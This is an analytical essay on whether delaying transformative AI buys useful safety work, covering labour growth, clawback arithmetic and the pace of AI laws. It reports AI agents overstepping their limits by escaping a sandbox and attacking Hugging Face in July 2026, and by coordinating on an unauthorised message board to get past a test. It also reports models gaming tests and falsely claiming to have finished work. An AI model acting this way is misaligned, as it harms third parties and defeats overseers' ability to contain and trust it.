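In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety systems deliberately switched off. Agents running on the models found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure and used it to escape their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. About 700 of them then spent six days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while looking for a way past the hacking test.

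Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it had been affected, and realised only on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives months before the attack that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This counts against the simplest version of the salience hypothesis, because the executives had both the models and the warnings and still added no protections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Exame's *Precisamos levar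 os riscos a sério* (2026) that the company slowed several runs and went through a painful overhaul of its processes, but only after the incident.

### What companies did

Anthropic's effort came in the opposite order. In a push that began in April 2026, three months before the break-in, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons: the company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had grown beyond what its monitoring could handle, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than the security team could protect it. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped most work on new features.

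This is the most direct evidence that capability alone can move people into protective work, although it is the company's own account. The shift was large for Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff a month earlier and McAleese had counted 40. But it was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. If 150 people each work two to three months, they contribute 25 to 40 person-years, around 5% of the yearly work of the technical researchers in McAleese's count. Much of that work went into protecting model weights and customer data, which does little to solve alignment.

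The April push also missed the hacking tests run by outside partners, during which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. The company discovered the break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In the following weeks it built software that stops a model when it tries to leave a test environment, moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes, extended monitoring to most internal use of agents, and asked outside testers to meet a common set of rules. Anthropic had increased its effort because of Mythos's capability, and it learned from the accidents where that effort was needed.

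OpenAI's staffing doesn't show a clear response. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that the company was merging safety with research as its safety head left, a decision it made before it knew about the attack. The Financial Times later reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had investigated the break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up or for working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI has agreed to give outside evaluators more access,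 which may matter more than any of these changes, but nobody has shown that its safety staff grew.

### What governments and voters did

Legislators responded faster. According to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. Since Obernolte was amending an existing bill, the incident probably sped up some work already under way.

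The biggest burst came about seven weeks later, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, California's governor had signed two AI bills, and senators were drafting another. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that none of these measures addresses the engineering failures behind the break-in, such as weak sandboxes. That is a fair criticism of the bills, though Anthropic, at least, was fixing its sandboxes without a legal requirement.

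Britain's October budget then included more than £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), an account by the technology trade association techUK. Only £120 million of that goes to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The rest pays for biosecurity and cyber defence, which protect mostly against misuse. techUK had lobbied for a larger institute budget, so the incidents were probably not the only cause of the funding.

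Public attention rose too, from a low level. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week after Coxon's resignation as in the whole year before. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice in the November elections, but more cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. The newsletter adds that many voters object to data centres because of noise and electricity bills, so some of this attention is unrelated to catastrophe risk.

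It is too early to see how 2026 affected research labour. Researchers submitted that year's conference papers before the break-in, so the first papers that could reflect it will appear in 2027. Training programmes recruit once or twice a year, and many had closed applications for their winter cohorts by October, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A student alarmed by the July news might begin a fellowship in mid-2027 and work independently in 2028. If TAI came in 2027, most of that new labour would arrive too late.

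### Reasons to doubt the hypothesis

Attention may fade. Safety effort could depend on AI capability and stay high for as long as powerful models exist, or it could depend on surprise and drop as people got used to them. Anthropic's engineers returned to their products even though Mythos was no less capable in June than in April, but this is weak evidence of fading because they had finished specific tasks. AI was still a major issue in November, but that was only four months after the break-in, too soon to tell whether attention will last. New alarms also keep coming. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that October's rush of mathematical results by AI was for many people "an extremely alarming warning shot", although it harmed nobody.

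The same events draw money into capabilities. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, about 45 times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety that year. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models by the day of the sale. If alarm and enthusiasm about AI rise together, some of the extra safety work only offsets the shorter timeline. Christiano replies that capabilities research is already so crowded that extra interest adds little, whereas policy is sensitive to how many people understand the risk. That seems right for small increases in interest, but it is harder to believe for an investment as large as Anthropic's.

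The most important objection is that many researchers never needed an alarm. Of the technical groups on McAleese's list, 39, or more than half, were founded in 2022 or earlier. Carlsmith recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Open Philanthropy's researchers were studying how soon transformative AI might come, how fast, and how dangerous it would be, well before most people took the subject seriously. Christiano rejected a version of this objection in 2023 because the amount, quality and relevance of policy research had all increased. But we would expect the same increase if safety effort followed the calendar, so it doesn't help distinguish the two views.

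Early researchers also affect how much an alarm achieves. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the break-in within weeks because both already existed. The Stanford Review sees the speed of the wider response as evidence of a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, citing shared funding and personal ties among the groups involved. A simpler explanation is that people who had worried about such an event for years were ready when it came. A larger field that grew on principle can make more use of each alarm, so β and γ in the formula are not independent.

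On this evidence, both β and γ are above zero, and γ is larger for government and for outsiders' papers than for the founding of technical groups.

### How the answer changes the value of a year

Suppose the field has the 3,150 researcher-years and 600 staff of the earlier example, and that TAI is a year away. During that year, growing capability raises labour either by 21% or, in a more dramatic case, twofold. Now add a second year before TAI arrives. The extra labour depends on what capability does in that year:

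| How the extra year passes | Gain if labour rises 21% in the final climb | Gain if labour doubles in the final climb |
|---|---|---|
| Effort follows capability, frozen at today's level | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Effort follows capability, same climb takes two years | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Effort follows capability, frozen just before TAI | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Effort follows the calendar, by any route | 2.8 points | 5.2 points |

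In the column where labour doubles, a year frozen at today's capability adds 600 researcher-years, because no advance in AI attracts more people. Stretching the climb to TAI from one year to two adds about 870, because the field spends twice as long at every level of capability, including the high levels at which it employs 1,000 people or more. Freezing just before TAI adds 1,200, because alarm is at its highest for the whole year. If labour follows the calendar, it keeps doubling whatever happens to capability, and the extra year adds about 1,730.

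For a given past growth rate, the salience hypothesis makes every kind of delay less valuable than a calendar forecast suggests, because holding back capability also holds back the growth of safety work. Under this hypothesis, the labour a delay adds also depends on when and how the delay happens, whereas under the calendar view every route adds the same labour. These differences are small if labour rises by only a fifth near the end, but large if it doubles, which is closer to what Christiano expects.

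The figure for a freeze just before TAI depends on people staying alarmed while nothing new happens. If labour fell steadily from 1,200 back to 600 during the frozen year, the gain would be 2.8 points, the same as for a slow climb. A freeze at a high level therefore keeps its advantage only if the extra researchers still have jobs and funding after the alarm fades.

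## Comparing a year now with a year just before transformative AI

If safety effort grows with AI capability, a year just before TAI adds more safety labour than a year at today's level. In 2023, Christiano made a case for late years that went beyond labour. He expected researchers close to TAI to reproduce dangerous failures in the lab and to study systems much more like the ones that could cause a catastrophe, while AI did a large part of the thinking.

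He guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful would probably be twice as good as a day in 2023, and in many cases much better. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two more doublings would make a late day worth four days in 2023, and three would make it worth eight.

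He also thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, but that the average gap was smaller. Both claims can fit a ratio of two. For example, if nine tenths of present work is worth a tenth as much as late work, and the remaining tenth contains ideas that everyone later builds on and is worth four times as much as late work, then present work is worth 0.49 times as much as late work on average. Late work is then about twice as valuable.

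Under the logarithmic formula, a field that adds 21% to its research stock in a year would have to add 46% for the year to be worth twice as much. For the year to be worth ten times as much, the stock would have to grow to 6.7 times its size. Starting from 3,150 researcher-years, that would take about 18,000 researcher-years of work in one year, or thirty times the present staff. The work could also count for more because it is more relevant, but the increase in relevance would have to be very large.

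There is some evidence for such a jump. Christiano's follow-ups to RLHF didn't work until he had a much larger model, and Anthropic learned where its monitoring was too weak only after its models had broken into real systems. Some work on weak models does carry over, though. For example, the training methods from Chen and colleagues' experiment kept working on models a few times larger. That increase is small compared with the distance to TAI, but it is evidence against the idea that nearly all early work is wasted.

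### Clawback and the break-even point

The late-to-early ratio matters most for judging work that speeds up AI. Such work rarely brings TAI forward by the full speed-up, because companies still need time to build chips, train staff and turn models into products. Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring TAI forward by only half a year. Slower progress later would cancel the other half year, and this cancelled part is called the clawback.

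Count a present year as worth 1. The speed-up loses one present year, at a cost of 1. It returns half a late year, and if late years are worth double, that half year is also worth 1, so the speed-up does no net harm. In general, with clawback c and a late-to-early ratio v, the speed-up breaks even when

c × v = 1.

Below 1 it does harm, and above 1 it helps. The table shows the result in present years for a speed-up of one year.

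| Clawback | Late years worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 lost | 1 lost | 1 lost |
| 0.25 | 0.75 lost | 0.5 lost | no change |
| 0.5 | 0.5 lost | no change | 1 gained |
| 0.9 | 0.1 lost | 0.8 gained | 2.6 gained |

The same arithmetic applies to delays, with the signs reversed. If faster progress later cancels half of a delay today, and a year just before transformative AI is worth more than twice as much as a year now, the delay does net harm.

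Christiano's figure of 0.5 was a guess only about improving the software that lets language models act as agents, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. Clawback has to average zero across all forms of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings TAI forward by exactly a day. He expected it to be high in neglected areas, since investors could quickly expand them later and use up the easy gains. He expected it to be well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing hardware, meaning that a day's speed-up in chips would bring TAI forward by more than a day. The break-even argument may therefore justify improving prompting methods, but it does little to justify building chip factories.

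Critics replied that AI capability grows exponentially, so a small early rise leads to a large gap later. The gap in capability does grow, but in any model where progress depends only on the level AI has already reached, a jump equal to one year of progress brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year, so clawback is zero. Clawback is positive if progress also depends on something the jump doesn't speed up, such as the supply of chips. It is negative if the jump attracts extra investment, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done.

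Clawback also assumes that somebody would have used the overhang, meaning the unused computing power or known methods, before TAI anyway. Critics pointed out that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, was known to a small circle for a few years before it spread. If a method could stay obscure until TAI arrived without it, publishing it early would not give back any time later. Christiano thought this example was weak, because the method spread about when models became good enough to benefit from it.

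Present time gains value as TAI comes closer, so v falls and speed-ups become harder to justify. Christiano thought that speeding up AI had been good on balance until around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI would have reached its 2023 level in about 2018. Progress after that would have been slower because companies would already have used up the easy gains, giving safety researchers more time with systems worth studying. By 2023 he thought that faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than people assumed. He also thought he was fairly likely to change his mind later, if it turned out that good safety work did not start until researchers had risky systems to study.

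### The phases Bostrom assumes

Bostrom quantifies the burst of safety progress that he expects between the creation of full AGI and its wide deployment. Until full AGI exists, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year, depending on the scenario. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, partly because researchers can use the new system in their work. The rate drops to 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on, as researchers run out of tractable problems.

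These are annual rates, so a rate of 70% lasting less than four months removes about 30% of the risk. If the risk is 20% when the system first exists, the years are worth the following amounts:

| Year | Slower rate of 5% | Slower rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Last year before the system exists | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| First year with the system | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Second year | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |
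| Third year | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Eighth year | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The first year with the system is worth four to eight times as much as the year before it. The second year is worth about as much as a year before the system existed, and later years are worth less. On these numbers, the late-to-early ratio is high for one extra year and much lower for ten. Partly for this reason, some of Bostrom's scenarios favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing.

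Bostrom assumes all of these rates and the length of each phase, and has no data for them. If the burst removed risk at 25% a year instead of 70%, the first year would be worth 5 points, and the ratio would fall to between two and five.

Experience in 2026 gives two reasons to expect a smaller burst. First, Astra's testers had access to the real system and still could not vouch for its safety. Such access is less useful if the system behaves differently under study. Second, the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. Bostrom's formula places the whole risk of catastrophe at launch, but a system dangerous enough to be worth studying could cause a catastrophe during the study. A year of research on it would then add some risk as well as remove some.

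### Research that more people cannot shorten

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, disputes the whole comparison. He thinks the scarce resource is time for work that must be done in sequence, which adding people cannot speed up.

His toy example supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. This could take 180 people five years or, more realistically, he suggests, 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 researcher-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. The four can run side by side, but nobody can finish any of them faster. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Shortening the timeline by two years makes success impossible, even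 if the work that shortened it also completed all 900 years of parallel research.

He thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. He compares finding these concepts to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without spending years rebuilding the basic ideas. He argues that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old concepts but young enough to abandon them. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large and well-funded field could not finish them in five years.

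Soares also doubts that the late years would last long. He expects several groups to reach the dangerous level at about the same time, key ideas to leak or be published, and excited developers to persuade themselves that going ahead is fine. The first year with the system, which Bostrom considers valuable, would require everyone who could deploy it to wait.

For serial work, v equals 1 in the break-even condition, because a serial step advances by one year in every calendar year, provided somebody is working on it. A year in 2026 therefore counts as much as the last year before TAI. So any speed-up with a clawback below 1 is a loss, and getting back Christiano's half year doesn't make up for losing a whole year.

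But Soares's numbers don't make a single year valuable in general. The steps need 25 years, so with 26 left, losing one year does no harm, but losing a second leaves too little time. With five years left, a sixth doesn't help. An extra year reliably has value only for someone unsure how long the steps take. If they might take anywhere from 2 to 50 years, with each doubling equally likely, going from five years to six adds 5.7 percentage points to the chance that there is enough time, while going from 25 to 26 adds 1.2. An extra year is worth more when few are left, but it makes no difference whether it is added at the beginning or the end of the remaining time.

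The premise that alignment contains long serial steps is as unmeasured as Bostrom's rates, but the history of physics gives it some support. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiments found evidence against it in 1887, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Doubling the number of physicists probably would not have halved that 18-year gap. But this example was chosen because it was slow, and many fields have moved quickly once they had something to experiment on. Christiano expects alignment to be like those fields. He thinks researchers should fix the problems they can already see one at a time, and that whether training produces deceptive systems is an open question for experiments.

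Someone unsure whether serial work binds can average the two views, weighting each by its probability. If a present year has the same value on both views, and a late year is worth four times as much when serial work doesn't bind and the same when it does, then a two-in-three chance that it binds gives an average ratio of two, which is also Christiano's guess.

### Which work gains from waiting

Christiano and Soares mostly disagree about how research works. Toby Ord had already asked in 2014 which kinds of labour are best done early and which are best done late. His main argument for late work was nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see what will help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety too early may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would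 have made it easy. Ord thought that specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other labour is worth more when it comes early. Changing a field's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way, and people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruiting can compound, and Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also listed Soares's point about serial depth, that some work must be done in order, like adding storeys to a skyscraper. He was least certain of this one, and the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

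This advice is about labour. Under the logarithmic formula, a steadily growing field gains as much from an extra calendar year early as from one late. An early year and a late year therefore differ in value only if they change how fast the field grows or how useful its work is.

In Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI scenarios, his colleagues' median guess was that work done in 2015 was 1.5 times as relevant to AI arriving within twenty years as to AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The middles of those periods are 35 years apart, so relevance rises by about 1% for each year that TAI is closer. Ord's figure of a tenth, spread over thirty years, gives about 8% a year. Over five years, the first rate makes work 6% more useful and the second 47%, both far short of tenfold. For work in 2031 to be ten times as useful as work in 2026, there would have to be an abrupt change,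 such as the arrival of a system that shows the dangerous behaviour.

Diminishing returns also favour work aimed at an early TAI. The median guess of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was that a later TAI would receive ten times as much total work. However, their median guess was also that the early scenario is only 0.22 times as likely. Multiplying the three medians gives the result of about three to one in favour of the early scenario. But the guesses varied widely. Multiplying the lowest guesses for each factor gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

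Nobody knows which year will be the last one, either. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives his median date for TAI as 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. A government that saves its one year of delay for the end has to recognise the end when it comes. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes avoiding this problem by starting at once and stretching the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. The slowdown would cover many ordinary years to be sure of including the valuable ones.

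Broad timelines also give slow projects a chance to succeed. Ord lists founding a research field, finishing a PhD and training students as things that people planning for three years would usually reject. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. If a project needs five years and TAI is four and a half years away, it will achieve nothing without an extra year. Like serial research, such projects benefit from the extra year whenever it comes.

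### Whether AI researchers favour safety or capabilities

AI that does research seems to be a strong reason to value late years more, since each late day would contain more work. Christiano noticed that this mostly drops out of his calculation. Suppose AI makes late capabilities research four times as fast. The half year of progress that was to come back now takes only an eighth of a year. If AI also makes safety research four times as fast, that eighth of a year contains as much safety work as the half year would have, and the speed-up still breaks even. With a_s for the factor by which AI speeds up safety research and a_c for the factor for capabilities, the condition becomes

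c × v × (a_s / a_c) = 1.

If safety research runs only twice as fast while capabilities research runs four times as fast, the left side falls from 1 to 0.5, and the speed-up is harmful again. So the comparison depends on which kind of research AI helps more.

Nobody has measured both factors in a comparable way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on automated AI research mixed. In a pilot study it describes, forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report warns that benchmarks of research engineering leave out real obstacles, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

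There is a good argument that automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the reasons in more detail. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark and adjusts the training, and an AI agent can repeat this cycle many times. A safety researcher can't test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. She has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave, and judge how much they reveal about the real system.

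Agents trained to satisfy human judges may learn to make the kinds of mistakes those judges miss. Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can catch many of these errors today because the tasks are easy to check.

Combining many results doesn't necessarily help, because copies of one model may share a blind spot. Suppose ten studies support a conclusion and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least one in twenty. Shared errors matter more when each generation of agents helps judge the next, because a mistake about one system can then pass to its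 successors.

However, Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded on failures that already had tests. Capabilities research at the largest companies also needs far more computing power than those experiments did, so a shortage could slow automated capabilities work while small safety experiments continued. Safety could therefore gain as much as capabilities on problems that people have learned to measure. On other problems, the present evidence suggests that capabilities gain more.

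If companies hold capabilities still for a year just before TAI, the capabilities factor doesn't matter, because they are using AI only to make existing systems safer. The gain from that year depends on what share of safety research AI can do reliably. If AI did the measurable part instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, safety research would run 1.7 times as fast if 40% of it were measurable and 3.3 times as fast if 70% were. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work without anyone having to check it.

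## Estimating what a year adds to laws, standards and oversight bodies

Governments would also use an extra year, but debates, consultations and notice periods would fill most of it, and AI can do little to shorten them. How much governments gain depends on how long a proposed rule and its penalties take to come into effect, and on whether anyone can enforce the rule by then.

### From first proposal to first penalty

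The table covers the main rules and bodies that deal with advanced AI.

| Rule or body | First proposal | Adoption or launch | Duties begin | Penalties possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | Apr 2021 | Jul 2024 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk products, such as medical devices | Apr 2021 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2028 | Aug 2028 |
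| EU technical standards | May 2023 | Oct 2026 (first one) | Voluntary | None |
| NIST risk framework | Jan 2021 | Jan 2023 | Voluntary | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | About 2020 | Dec 2023 | Voluntary | None |
| British and American safety institutes | 2023 | Nov 2023 | None | None |
| Anthropic's safety framework | 2023 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2023 | Jan 2026, under California's law |
| California's law | Feb 2024 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 |
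| New York's law | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Illinois's law: registration and incident reports | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 |
| Illinois's law: safety frameworks and audits | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2028 | Jan 2028 |

NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Most of the EU dates come from the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Illinois start dates come from the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

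The EU's AI Act will have taken more than seven years from its first proposal to when its last duties take effect. Drafting took over three of those years, partly because the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, that was not in the 2021 proposal. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published their first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

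The Act presumes that a company following the standards complies with the law. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what the Act requires. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, which are closer to TAI than hiring software is. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first one again took 41 months, that standard would arrive in June 2030.

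Voluntary rules move faster than binding ones, since nobody has to agree on penalties. Congress ordered the NIST framework in a law enacted in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later, after several rounds of public comment. The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and launched its safety institute that November. Company frameworks are quickest, since only the company has to agree, but a company can weaken one just as quickly. Illinois will let a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

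American states took about two years to pass AI safety laws. The main obstacle in California was political. The governor vetoed a first bill in September 2024, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened its successor, which lost safety and liability provisions. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Legislators then rewrote it to match California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

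Illinois moved faster because it could copy earlier laws. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an early version, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), in February 2026, and the governor signed the final law in July. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and it passed the House 110–0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Even so, lawmakers moved the main start date from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, a trade group, had complained that private auditors would have to judge AI safety without any national standards.

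These delays affect what an extra year is worth when the rate of new laws changes. If legislatures steadily pass one law on advanced AI a year and each takes effect two years later, an extra year still adds one law. But a law first proposed in response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would take effect in the middle of 2028 if it took as long as California's, too late for TAI at the end of 2027 but in time for TAI at the end of 2028.

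### Rules that grew weaker while people waited

The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them by 16 months, and the duties for high-risk products by a year. The postponement took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, while the original duties took 39 months to adopt.

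Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the official reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The postponement will also permanently exempt many systems sold during the extra months, because a high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly.

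The Omnibus also strengthened some rules by adding new prohibitions and better enforcement tools. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the EU only gave itself more time. Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint.

In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws is the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal challenges so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's. Facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado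 replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

Congress has been less willing to override the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The House's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three main subjects of the Illinois law. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

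### The end of 2027 against the end of 2028

Suppose TAI arrives on the last day of 2027, or else a year later. By late November 2026 none of the scheduled dates had moved again, so the duties in force would be these:

| | In force at the end of 2027 | Added by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Bans on certain practices; duties for general-purpose models; labels on AI-generated content; duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
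| California | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Nothing scheduled |
| New York | Registration; published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing scheduled |
| Illinois | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Published frameworks; yearly independent audits |

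The rules for toys and lifts have little to do with catastrophe risk. The Illinois frameworks largely repeat what California and New York already require, and all three laws cover nearly every major developer because their models are available in those states. The yearly audit is the only scheduled addition that is both new and relevant to catastrophe risk, and it would still be in its first round. A company could finish its first audit late in 2028 and then have 30 days to publish a summary.

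The extra year also gives regulators more time to enforce duties that would have started before TAI anyway. The EU's duties for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, so regulators would have four weeks to enforce them before TAI arrived on the earlier schedule, and almost thirteen months on the later one.

The same table drawn up in January 2026 would have had an empty right-hand column, because the EU's duties were all due to start by August 2027 and Illinois had no such law. One addition is there because Illinois has since passed a law, and the other because the EU postponed its product rules. The postponement makes an extra year look more valuable because it leaves the world less protected if TAI comes early. An estimator who credits the year with the EU's rules should remember that it only restores protection lost to the postponement.

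The dates could slip again. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on when standards are published. But the original dates were fixed too, and most of the standards are still missing.

More importantly, the table leaves out laws that nobody has passed yet. Illinois and California each took about a year to go from introducing their final bill to imposing the first duties, so a bill modeled on theirs and introduced in early 2027 could take effect in early 2028, within the extra year. There will probably be several such bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026, and they think states may move faster than Congress. In Utah, the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols,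 incident reports and whistleblowers that he withdrew earlier in 2026.

The total number of AI laws is a poor guide to how much they will add to safety. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but of that year's laws, only California's and New York's dealt with catastrophes caused by the largest models. At the recent pace, an extra year would bring one or two more such laws. Each similar law adds less than the one before, because the companies already follow the same rules elsewhere. A law in a fifth state would mainly allow another attorney general to sue.

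A federal law could add much more. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is close to the danger people worry about with TAI. But the new Democratic majorities don't guarantee that it will pass. A Senate majority of 56 is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The extra year in this example ends three weeks before Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, so a delay of thirteen months might do more for federal law than one of twelve, because a new president could then sign a bill.

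If policy follows AI capability, as Christiano believes, a year without capability gains would produce fewer new laws than a year in which AI kept improving. Duties already scheduled to take effect would start in either case, so their contribution to the estimate depends least on how the year is gained.

### Whether anyone can use the rules

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state office responsible for it announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026, with more hires to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state has also opened an independent centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help review company frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the centre's backing at $55 million. An office this new will be able to do more at the end of 2028 than at the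 end of 2027, even if no law changes.

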